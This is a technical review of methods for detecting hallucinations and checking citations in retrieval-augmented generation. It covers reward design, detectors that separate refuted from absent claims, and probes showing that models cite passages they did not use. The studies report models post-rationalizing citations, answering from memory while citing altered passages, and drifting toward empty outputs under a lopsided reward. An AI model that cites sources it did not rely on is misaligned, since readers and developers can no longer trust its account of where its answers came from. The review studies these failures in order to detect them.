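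This method rewards whole responses that resemble those of a better model. It doesn't check individual quotations, and the justification is free text, so a reader may still have to search the document for the passage.

On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled datasets, HalluGuard had a balanced accuracy of 75.7%, compared with 73.8% for the same model before training and 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B. On the RAG portion, HalluGuard and MiniCheck-7B tied at 84.0%, but the same model before training reached 83.7%. HalluGuard caught 984 of the 1,266 hallucinated claims in that portion and wrongly flagged 1,396 grounded ones, so about 59% of its flags were false alarms.

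GPT-4o rated the relevance of HalluGuard's justifications at 4.36 out of 5, close to the 32B model's 4.41. The 0.6B model still scored 3.72, although its balanced accuracy on the same data was only 14.9%, partly because malformed output counted as wrong. GPT-4o therefore seems to be a lenient judge of justifications. The human evaluation of 100 training pairs confirmed that people usually preferred the larger model's response, but it did not cover HalluGuard's own justifications.

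### RL4HS: a reward for finding the wrong words

*Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RL4HS, a method that trains a model to reason and then list the hallucinated words in an answer. The reward is the F1 overlap between those words and the ones that human annotators marked. If the answer has no hallucinations and the model lists none, the reward is 1.

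This reward made the model too cautious. The model earns the full reward on a clean answer by returning an empty list, but on a hallucinated answer it must identify the exact hallucinated words. Training therefore favoured empty lists, and recall fell.

Su and colleagues halve the advantages for clean answers instead of the rewards, because halving the rewards would leave the advantages unchanged. If four responses to a clean answer earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 give the same advantages because the standard deviation also halves. For the 7B model, halving the advantages raised average recall on RAGTruth from 47.3% to 51.2% and F1 from 54.2 to 55.9, while precision fell by two points.

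The same 7B model reached an F1 of only 50.1 when it was trained to imitate the annotations without reasoning. A 14B version of RL4HS reached 58.3, compared with 51.2 for OpenAI's o3, a much larger general reasoning model.

RL4HS returns no source passage, and its reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning. In the paper's example, an AI-written restaurant description mentions "catering services", which the restaurant's data doesn't list. The trained model correctly marks those two words, but its reasoning describes them as a possible "typo or misinterpretation" without clearly stating that the data lacks them. Su and colleagues describe this reasoning as genuine and faithful. The example better supports the narrower conclusion that the model learned to find the words it was rewarded for finding.

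### Rewarding the right passage

Veri-R1 directly rewards the model for citing the right evidence. The model searches a collection of texts for up to three rounds, then returns one of FEVER's three labels and the identifiers of its evidence passages. The evidence reward is the number of passages that appear in both the model's list and the gold list, divided by the number that appear in either.

A correct label is worth 2 points, but for a supported or refuted claim the model gets both points only if it found all the gold evidence. It gets 1 point for finding more than half and none otherwise. A valid format adds 1 point. The table applies these rules to c2, "120 adults received the drug", assuming that the model correctly answers "supported":

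| Evidence returned | Label | Evidence | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 and s4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| s1, s2, s3 and s4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| s4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| s2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

SEVA's reward would be the same for all four responses if the fields were properly filled in. He et al. report gains of up to 22 percentage points in label accuracy and up to 150% in the evidence score.

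The drawback is that someone has to annotate the gold evidence, and the model loses points for citing good evidence that the annotators missed. He and colleagues reduced annotation errors by keeping only the claims for which GPT-4o found the right label and exactly the gold evidence, about 70% of the total. This filter probably also removed many of the harder claims.

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8B checker without gold evidence. The checker writes an explanation, and a weaker model receives it along with the document and the claim. If the weaker model chooses the correct label, the explanation earns a point. Si and colleagues report that FaithLens detects hallucinations more accurately than GPT-5.2 and o3. But an explanation could also earn the point by just stating the right verdict, or because the weaker model would have been right without it.

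*Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to extract evidence when answering questions about long texts, includes the kind of human check that SEVA lacks. Three annotators judged whether the extracted evidence alone was enough to derive the answer, without knowing which model had produced it. The evidence was sufficient in 97.3% of cases, compared with 92.6% for a model trained with standard reinforcement learning. The sample was limited to 100 questions that both models had answered correctly, so it doesn't show how good the evidence is when the answer is wrong.

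### Does giving evidence cost accuracy?

SEVA's F1 on ClearFacts is 12 points below MiniCheck-7B's. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, saying that MiniCheck was trained on 57,000 examples and SEVA on about 5,000. The 57,000 figure appears to be a mix-up, since Seo and colleagues report 35,000 examples for MiniCheck and used 57,000 ANLI examples to train a model of their own. Even so, MiniCheck was trained on about seven times as many examples as SEVA. It also started from a different and larger model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the output format.

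In ClearCheck, the same trained model scored 83.8 whether it wrote out its reasoning or gave only a label. A version trained only to give labels scored 80.9, so learning to explain the verdicts seems to have helped. With a different base model, answering directly scored slightly higher (82.8) than writing out the reasoning (81.9). In HalluGuard, switching off the reasoning before the verdict lowered balanced accuracy from 75.7% to 67.6%, but that comparison is less fair because the model had been trained to reason first.

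The training data matters. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, a 770-million-parameter model trained on 163,000 ANLI examples reached a balanced accuracy of 61.4%. The same base model reached 74.7% with only 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them written for checking claims against documents. A larger model that Seo and colleagues trained only on ANLI scored 81.7 on ClearFacts with written reasoning, so ANLI can produce a strong checker that gives its reasoning.

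The quality of the model that writes the training examples may matter too. SEVA was trained on examples from GPT-4o-mini and scored 69.0, just below GPT-4o-mini's 69.8. ClearCheck was trained on examples from Llama 3.1 405B and scored 83.8 on ClearFacts, where Llama scores 86.5 when its prompt includes a few examples. Training SEVA on examples from a better model might therefore raise its accuracy without changing its output format.

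Most of the gap is thus more likely due to differences in data and base models than to the evidence itself. However, ClearCheck and HalluGuard write free text, which may be easier than aligning exact spans and filling in SEVA's other fields. Measuring how much SEVA's format hurts performance would require training the same model on the same 4,992 claims with labels only, and Yuan and colleagues' comparison doesn't include such a model.

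## Claims the source refutes and claims it never mentions

SEVA, HalluGuard and MiniCheck each use a single label for claims that the source refutes and claims that it never mentions. A diagnostic that shows its evidence has to separate them. In the drug-trial example, the verdict on c3 ("No participant left the study early") comes with s3, and a reader can compare the two sentences in seconds. For c4 ("The drug was approved in 2024"), the source has no sentence to compare, so the checker can only report that it found nothing, and the reader has to trust that the search was thorough.

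The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has a language model write an encyclopedia, separates refuted claims from those the evidence never mentions. The checker may choose "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with the claim. For example, "founded in 1920" in the evidence refutes the claim "founded in 1850". If the evidence doesn't mention the founding, the verdict is "insufficient". Without this rule, according to the paper, a judge treats unmentioned claims as refuted and overcounts false claims.

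A single passage can refute a claim that something is missing, as s3 refutes c3. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI-written peer review that wrongly criticises a paper for lacking a baseline. The paragraph describing the baseline refutes the criticism. If the criticism were correct, only the whole paper could support it.

Some cases fall between the two labels. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes claims that, according to the evidence, came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The benchmark labels them refuted, but the judge chose "not enough information" because the passages don't discuss the event itself. Either label is defensible, and a reader would want to see the passage about the site with either one.

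### Flagging words that have no match in the source

Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, use a small encoder, a model that turns each word into a vector representing its meaning in context. They assume that the source usually makes it possible to guess a hidden word of the answer if the word is faithful, but not if the generator invented it. The method has four steps:

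1. Hide one word of the answer and give the encoder the source and the rest of the answer.
2. Compare the vector for the hidden word with the vector for every word in the source. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
3. Link the hidden word to the most similar source word.
4. Flag the hidden word as a hallucination if the similarity is below 0.68.

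The program repeats this for every word in the answer. Yamada and Arase trained the encoder on RAGTruth, in which annotators marked the hallucinated words but did not link them to the source. During training, the program hides whole phrases and adds two similarities, one for the start and one for the end of the best-matching source phrase. Training pushes this sum above 1.4 for faithful phrases and below 0.8 for hallucinated ones. The threshold of 0.68 for single words gave the best F1 on 1,000 other examples.

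The paper prints five examples:

| Word in the answer | Linked source text | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "April" | "April" | 0.782 | faithful, passed |
| "threshold" | "a certain value" | 0.767 | faithful, passed |
| "found" | "located" | 0.723 | faithful, passed |
| "twenty" | "four" | 0.471 | hallucinated, caught |
| "urged" | "oppose" | 0.787 | hallucinated, missed |

The "twenty" comes from an answer that says a disability law applies to employers with twenty or more employees, but the source says four to fifteen. The link to "four" shows the reader where to look. In the last example, a pharmacists' association opposes laws that require or prohibit pharmacists' participation in lethal injections, but the answer says it urged laws that prohibit participation. The encoder matched "urged" to the right source word, but with a higher similarity than any of the three faithful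 words received. A threshold high enough to catch "urged" would also flag all three faithful words.

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, use an encoder more directly. It reads the source, the question and the answer once, and gives each word of the answer a probability of being hallucinated. Neighbouring words with probabilities above 0.5 form a highlighted span. LettuceDetect returns no source passage, and its training treated contradictions and unsupported additions as one class. Yamada and Arase compared the two methods using the same base encoder. They give no combined score for the two tasks:

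| Task | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | LettuceDetect | 66.9% | 62.1% | 64.4% |
| Answers to questions | Yamada and Arase | 40.9% | 82.7% | 54.8% |
| Summaries | LettuceDetect | 60.2% | 35.5% | 44.6% |
| Summaries | Yamada and Arase | 42.8% | 38.0% | 40.3% |

The links to the source thus come with F1 scores about 10 points lower on answers and 4 points lower on summaries. These scores are measured against RAGTruth's original labels, which miss many hallucinations. Producing the links also takes more computation. LettuceDetect processes 30 to 60 examples per second on one GPU, whereas Yamada and Arase's encoder must reprocess the source for every word of the answer.

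One of the two researchers assessed the links by rating 700 words from 70 outputs. "Baseless" words add something the source doesn't contain, and "conflict" words contradict the source.

| Type of word | Number | Exact evidence | Relevant sentence | Irrelevant link | Wrong verdict on the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 588 | 188 | 267 | 59 | 74 |
| Baseless | 71 | 40 | 0 | 19 | 12 |
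| Conflict | 41 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 32 |

For 77% of the faithful words, the link led to the exact evidence or a relevant sentence. The 40 top ratings for baseless words went to links to punctuation marks or words such as "the", which the rater gave full marks when the source had nothing relevant. Such links are a reasonable way for the method to show that evidence is absent, but a tool should hide them because a highlighted comma would confuse the reader. For words that conflicted with the source, the method missed 32 of 41, and only five links were useful.

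The full test set shows the same pattern, with recall of 75.8% on evident baseless text and 15.8% on evident conflicts. The high overall recall on answers to questions hides this weakness because conflicts make up only about 7% of the hallucinated text there, compared with 34% in summaries.

### Why similarity misses contradictions

A refuting passage usually discusses the same thing as the claim and differs in one detail. Kovács and Recski give an example from RAGTruth in which an answer has the third quartile splitting off the "highest 75%" of the data. The source has "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)", which contains both "highest" and "75%" but doesn't pair them.

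A faithful rewording can have less word overlap with the source than a contradiction does. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) measured overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Reversals made by a small edit, such as adding "not", had an average overlap of 0.715 with the original sentence, while faithful restatements averaged 0.062.

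Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, explain why no similarity score can identify contradictions by itself. For example, the statement "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010" and a paraphrase of it both contradict a sentence that gives the figure as 1,400. If a high similarity score meant contradiction, the statement and its paraphrase would both have to be close to that sentence. They would then also be close to each other, so the score would wrongly mark them as contradicting each other.

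Their own method adds a second score, which they call the clash. It describes each text by a number of slots, n. For each slot c, a commitment a between 0 and 1 records whether the text fills the slot, and a value v, which is a short list of numbers, records what it fills the slot with. For a query q and a stored passage d, the clash is

K(q, d) = (1/n) × Σ a_c(q) × a_c(d) × ‖v_c(q) − v_c(d)‖²

A slot adds to the clash only if both texts fill it and their values differ. If the query also mentions 200 dogs and the passage doesn't, the passage's commitment for that slot is close to 0 and there is no clash. A refuted claim therefore fills a slot that the source fills with a different value, while a claim that is not found fills a slot that the source leaves empty.

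However, the trained model did not learn this distinction. It filled every slot for every passage, and the values mostly recorded which numbers a sentence contained. The size of the numbers made no difference, so "about 1,200" conflicted with "1,250" as much as 1,200 did with 9,000.

Banerjee and Usbeck tested their method on 3,932 queries based on real Wikipedia edits. For each query, the collection contained one sentence that agreed with it and a nearly identical one that contradicted it. Cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence higher for 1.2% of queries, and their method for 39.9%. The test is deliberately hard, because each query rewords the agreeing sentence and the methods can only compare stored vectors. Similarity is still a good way to find a refuting passage, since it brings up sentences on the same subject. A checker has to read the passage and the claim together to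 notice the conflict.

### How often RT4CHART shows the refuting passage

RT4CHART does this with a language model as the judge. Yu and colleagues compared it with a single prompt to the same model on RAGTruth-Enhance, where they had also marked the source text that refutes each contradicted claim.

| Task | Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting answers that contradict the source | RT4CHART | 62.9% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
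| Detecting answers that contradict the source | Single prompt | 42.0% | 27.5% | 33.2% |
| Finding the refuting text | RT4CHART | 51.1% | 59.1% | 54.8% |
| Finding the refuting text | Single prompt | 36.5% | 34.9% | 35.7% |

The scores for finding the refuting text count only answers in which the checker correctly detected a contradiction. For RT4CHART, this excludes the 59% of contradictory answers it missed and the 37% of its contradiction verdicts that were wrong, for which no passage it showed could have been correct.

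Without this condition, a rough estimate of the F1 is about 28%, half the reported figure. If every answer has about the same amount of refuting text, RT4CHART finds about 24% of the refuting text in the benchmark (0.409 × 0.591). If the passages it gives for wrong contradiction verdicts are also of similar length, about 32% of the text it presents as refuting is correct (0.629 × 0.511). The condition also weakens the comparison with the single prompt, because each checker is scored on a different set of answers.

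A detector can miss a contradiction and still flag the answer as hallucinated. RT4CHART flagged 92% of the hallucinated answers in this benchmark, so it must have labelled many contradicted claims "not found" or flagged another claim in the same answer. The reader then gets a warning but not the passage that refutes the claim.

### Model judges can find absent claims harder

By contrast, *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) presents a legal benchmark in which half of the claims are refuted and a quarter are not found. The benchmark uses 85 decisions of New York's highest court. A language model wrote 849 supported claims in the style of the short explanations that lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that …)". It then altered these to create the other claims, for a total of 3,396.

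To create refuted claims, the model swapped names, reversed outcomes, changed conditions, or attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge. To create absent claims, it added a precedent that the decision doesn't cite, a procedural detail that it omits, or an argument that it doesn't discuss. Seven language models then judged each claim with the full decision in the prompt. The table shows how often they wrongly answered "supported":

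| Model | Refuted claims accepted | Absent claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.37% | 3.67% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.18% | 9.55% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.41% | 8.25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.95% | 12.60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.73% | 13.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.14% | 11.66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.42% | 48.76% |

Every model accepted claims absent from the source more often than claims the source refuted, although the difference was tiny for Gemini 3 Flash. That model also seems to have written the claims, which may have made them easier for it to judge.

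This result is compatible with Yamada and Arase's because the checkers and the absent claims both differ. Their encoder matches words, so it easily detects an addition with no counterpart in the source but can miss a contradiction that resembles the source text. A language model can detect that "reversed" contradicts "affirmed", and for a contradiction it has a specific sentence to compare with the claim. For an absent claim, it has to rule out support anywhere in the decision. This is especially difficult with the legal claims, because the model that wrote them was given the full decision and told to keep to its topic and vocabulary.

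Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, show how much the training examples for absent claims matter. They trained classifiers on scientific claims, changing only the evidence in the "not enough information" examples. A classifier trained with a blank placeholder as the evidence identified other blank examples perfectly. But it recognised none of 54 human-checked cases in which the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient. A classifier trained with unrelated passages recognised 22% of these cases and labelled 57% of them as supported.

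A checker's bias toward one verdict can also reverse the pattern. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96% of the 54 cases without extra training, partly because it labelled 45% of all test claims "not enough information", when only 34.5% had that label. It labelled only 9% "refuted", although 23% were. Such a checker scores well on absent claims and poorly on contradictions, so a developer should measure the two error rates separately for each checker and each kind of source.

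Models can also judge claims from memory instead of the supplied evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withheld the annotated evidence for 300 claims and supplied only material written for other claims. A 9-billion-parameter judge still gave definite verdicts on 43 claims, 27 of them correct, and a 27-billion-parameter judge gave definite verdicts on 21, 17 of them correct. This suggests that the models often relied on memory. Such a verdict may be correct, but the diagnostic has no passage to link to it.

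Research on omissions concerns the reverse problem, text that leaves out something in the source, so it doesn't directly explain why claims the source never mentions are hard to check. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave models a text and a copy with parts removed. The models were much worse at listing what was missing than at finding inserted text, possibly because a gap contains nothing for the model's attention to focus on. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared AI judges' scores for flawed and clean versions of clinical notes. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when it had added or altered content, but in only 50–63% when it left out a fact. The ranges reflect different judge designs, and chance is 50%.

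In both studies, the missing information is source content that the output omits. A claim the source never mentions is instead content that the output adds, which Fox and colleagues' judges detected fairly well.

### What to show when the search finds nothing

A "not found" verdict has no evidence span, but a diagnostic can still show what it searched, the nearest passage and the missing element. For example, one claim in the legal benchmark describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision never uses those words and only names the provision that the defendant violated, Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a). Demir and Canbaz acknowledge that the claim describes the law accurately but label it "not found". Models often accepted the claim.

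| Shown to the reader | "The drug was approved in 2024" | "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident" |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | s1 to s4, the whole report | The whole decision |
| Nearest passage | s4, which mentions the drug | The sentence naming § 600 (2) (a) |
| Missing element | Any statement about approval | What § 600 (2) (a) prohibits |

A lawyer who knows the provision could accept the second claim immediately, and anyone else would know what to look up. If the claim were marked only "not found", a correct description would look like an invention.

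The record of what was searched should show whether the detector read the whole source or only some chunks. RT4CHART's second pass over the whole source raised F1 for detecting unsupported claims by 0.205 on RAGTruth-Enhance. But a complete search doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports verdicts of "not enough information" on claims for which the judge had all the necessary evidence.

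An ordinary similarity search can supply the nearest passage, but a reader may mistake it for support, just as Qiu and colleagues' classifiers misclassified related but insufficient evidence as support. The tool should therefore label it "nearest passage, not evidence" and store it separately, leaving the set of evidence spans empty.

*PROSE* (2026), a paper on bias in models that predict court judgments, has a useful format for recording the missing element. One of its prompts has a model create cases with too few facts to establish a charge. For each case, the model must record which necessary support is missing and why the remaining facts can't supply it. Requiring this explanation helps prevent the model from overlooking an implied fact. In the drug trial, a checker might report that the number 120 is missing from the source, but it could not explain why s1 and s4 fail to supply the number,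 because they imply it.

A checker could identify the missing element by searching the source for each part of the claim separately, such as "the drug was approved" and "in 2024". Fox and colleagues found that judges were better at detecting omissions in notes if they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A pipeline that did this caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Fox and colleagues did not test searching a source for the parts of a claim, and even the single prompt missed most of the notes with omissions.

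An omission is more informative if the source is a complete record of the matter. A court decision contains every precedent the court discusses in it, so a claim that the decision distinguishes a case it never mentions is false, not just unsupported. The trial report is not a record of regulatory approvals, so the fact that it doesn't mention approval is not evidence either way. Demir and Canbaz label both kinds of claim "not found", but a diagnostic could include a note when the source should contain the information.

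Invented precedents were also the hardest absent claims for the models, with an average accuracy of 72%. A program that searches the decision for the case name would catch most of them if it allowed for abbreviations.

### Partial support and conflicting sources

Two passages may each support only part of a claim but together support all of it, as s1 and s4 do for c2 ("120 adults received the drug"). *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* describes two cases in which a judge reached the right verdict by combining two passages and marked each as partial support. The final verdict was still "not enough information" because neither passage alone had the required label.

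Comparing the verdict with the passage labels is still a useful check. In five other cases from the same paper, the judge's reasoning and passage labels both indicated that the claim was refuted, but its verdict was "supported". Two of those claims contained a negation, as c3 does. The remedy is to label the set of passages as well as each passage, and to compare the verdict with the set's label.

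If no passage supplies the rest, it is best to split the claim. For example, if the summary had stated that the trial enrolled 240 adults in Ohio, the diagnostic could show s1 as evidence for the 240 adults and report the location as not found. Under *LLMpedia*'s rule, the unsplit claim would be "insufficient" because the evidence addresses only part of it.

A source made up of several documents may both support and refute a claim. Suppose one report says a trial enrolled 240 adults and a second says 204. If the generator correctly copies the first report's number and writes "The trial enrolled 240 adults", RT4CHART's first pass would still mark the claim as refuted, because it ranks refutation above support.

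*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* includes a fourth verdict, "conflicting". A diagnostic with that verdict can show the supporting and refuting passages side by side, with each document's title and date, so the reader can check whether the documents really disagree. For example, a press release stating that 238 adults completed the trial would not conflict with s1, because s3 reports that two patients left.

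## Whether the passage shown is the one that was used

A diagnostic that links the claim "The trial enrolled 240 adults" to passage s1 shows that s1 supports the claim, but not that the generator used s1. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the source and see whether the output changes.

### Who needs support and who needs use

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also causally influenced it. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that it is Berlin, and another only praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that already knows the answer may cite the first document because it agrees with that answer, and the output will look the same as if the model had taken the answer from the document. This citation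 is correct but post-rationalized. If the model cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", the cited document neither supports the answer nor was used to produce it.

A reader who wants to know whether Berlin is the capital needs only a passage that supports the claim. The first document does this, regardless of how the model arrived at its answer.

A developer looking for the cause of an error needs to know what the generator used. Suppose the hospital corrects the number of adults in its trial report from 240 to 204. A generator that takes the number from s1 will now write 204. One that relies on memory may keep writing 240 and citing s1, and moving the citation to a better passage would not fix the generator.

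The passage that supports a claim can also differ from the passage the generator used. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls evidence of support "corroborative" and evidence of use "contributive". If a generator misreads s3 and writes that two patients in the placebo group left because of nausea, no sentence in the report supports the claim, but a test for use should return s3, which is the sentence the developer needs to see.

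### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by copying a few words of an answer into another document and running the model again. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG. The model cited the altered document for the copied words in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random. The rate was 57% for relevant documents that the model had not previously cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else. These percentages cover only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer.

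Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. Their main version has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five numbered passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program takes the four consecutive words of a sentence that have the most characters, and adds them to the end of a passage that the answer did not cite.
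3. The model answers again from the altered passages. The program finds the matching sentence and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

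The control measures how often the model would have cited the passage anyway:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version, the second term is zero by design. Because the model always picks the most probable next word, removing the planted words, which restores the original prompt, makes it repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

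The first column of results below is for Qwen2.5-7B. The other three are for search agents that other researchers trained from the same model, with reinforcement learning that mainly rewards correct final answers. The passages come from Wikipedia, except in RAGTruth, which uses other web pages.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
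| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan found no sign that rewarding correct answers makes citations more faithful. The only statistically significant change was a worsening of 3 percentage points for R-Search on RAGTruth. But the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points, half the original model's rate on Natural Questions, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also had to use the five supplied passages, although they had been trained to run their own searches.

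### Why a rate of 90% can mean nothing

Khan and Bhuyan also planted words in passages that the first answer had cited for a different sentence. Counting any citation of the altered passage gives rates between 79% and 90%, which looks like severe post-rationalization.

However, the program had chosen those passages because the model cited them, so the control rate, measured without the planted words, is 100%. Subtracting 100% can never give a positive result, so this way of counting cannot detect post-rationalization. The attributable rates are negative, from −10 to −21 points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the planted claim, the control rate fell to almost zero and the attributable rates were 11–20%. Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

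This doesn't necessarily undermine the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found with a similar choice of documents, because they say they counted citations for the planted statement. Their rates may be higher partly because of the citation format. Command R+ can cite several documents for one statement, so it can add the altered document without dropping the original, whereas Qwen2.5-7B had to choose one.

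### What a moved citation shows

The planted words can themselves support the claim. For the claim "The trial enrolled 240 adults", Khan and Bhuyan's rule would select "trial enrolled 240 adults". Any passage with those words added states the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies. The objection is weaker for Wallat and colleagues, whose planted statements were usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".

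Even in the Ledger case, where the added words are only a fragment, the moved citation doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article or remembered it. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, but the probe shows only that, for about that share of claims on two of the three Wikipedia datasets, four copied words are enough to change which passage the model cites.

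A citation that stays the same doesn't prove that the model used the passage either, since the model could answer from memory and then carefully pick the passage that best supports its answer.

Experiments on a model's internal activations also suggest that citing can be separate from answering. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then swapped activations between the two runs to see which ones affected the citation. Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on the document and the question mentioning the same entity, such as Uganda. The activations at the answer were not among the most decisive. This would explain why a model can cite a plot summary that mentions the Joker for a claim about the Joker.

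### Changing the fact instead of the citation

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test more directly where an answer came from. They find a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. The model used the passages if its new answer contains the false number, and relied on memory if it still contains the original.

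When the date in the passages had been changed to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. In another case, it followed the altered passages and dated the first iPhone to 1967.

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, 14-billion-parameter model. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89–100% of their claims from memory, about the same rate as for their other claims.

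These rates depend on how believable the false number is. When the dates were two to five years off, 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims came from memory, compared with 16.3% when they were 120 to 200 years off. A model may process the passage correctly and still reject an absurd date, so the smaller change gives the better estimate.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify the claims from memory with entailment classifiers, which did no better than chance. The researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so none of the cited passages agreed with the claims from memory. A good support checker should have rejected those claims, but the classifiers missed the contradiction. Abbas and colleagues instead explain the result by saying that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so a check for support can't expose it. That is true of ordinary post-rationalization,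 but it can't explain this result.

### Removing a passage

A removal test deletes a passage and measures how much less likely the generator becomes to write the same statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the drop in log-probability:

drop = ln P(statement | full source) − ln P(statement | source without the passage)

Say the generator gives "The trial enrolled 240 adults" a probability of 0.88 with the full report and 0.05 without s1. The drop in log probability is ln(0.88 / 0.05), or about 2.9. Deleting s2, which is about pain scores, leaves the probability at 0.88, so the drop is zero. For "120 adults received the drug", deleting either s1 or s4 should cause a large drop, because the calculation needs both.

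Deleting sentences one at a time takes a separate run for every sentence. ContextCite instead deletes random sets of sentences, each time keeping about half of the source, and records the probability p of the original statement. It then fits a linear model to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is deleted, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. In the example, if b = −3, w₁ = 5 and all other weights are zero, the probability is 0.88 with s1 and 0.05 without it.

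The fitting method (LASSO) pushes small weights to zero. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so this works well with a small number of deletions. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 random deletions for a source of 98 sentences. In their tests, ContextCite matched or beat simpler methods, such as scoring sentences by the model's attention weights. It also ranked a malicious instruction hidden in the source as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

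Asking the model which passage mattered takes less computation than deleting passages, but *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) concludes that such self-reports can't be trusted. It had a model name the document whose removal would change its decision most, then compared the replies with actual deletions on 200 questions.

### Why single deletions can mislead

Suppose the report also contains a fifth sentence, s5: "In total, 240 adults took part." Deleting either s1 or s5 alone now changes nothing, because the other still gives the number. A test that deletes one sentence at a time therefore gives both sentences a score of zero, although the claim depends on the report.

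When two sentences each give the model enough support for a claim, ContextCite sometimes deletes both, so it detects that the claim depends on them but splits the credit between them. If the claim's probability is 0.88 with at least one of the sentences and 0.05 with neither, a linear fit to the log-odds gives each sentence a weight of about 2.5, instead of the 5 it would get if the other sentence weren't in the source.

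Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this effect in long PDF documents, where a sentence often repeats a number from a chart. For about a fifth of the questions in their main test sample, such a copy appeared outside the passage that the benchmark marks as evidence. They then selected pages containing both a fact and its copy, and had four models answer questions from those pages.

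Masking the marked evidence left 76–94% of the correct answers still correct, while masking every known copy as well left 20–53%. So for 41–56% of the correct answers, the usual test would have found the marked passage unnecessary even though the answer depended on the fact. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model. On the same material, ContextCite gave passages with copies about a third of the score it gave passages without copies.

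Masking every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact, but it can't show which copy the model read. It also requires finding every copy. An automatic method that searched for copies and used a model to verify them closed 78% of the gap between masking one passage and masking all the copies.

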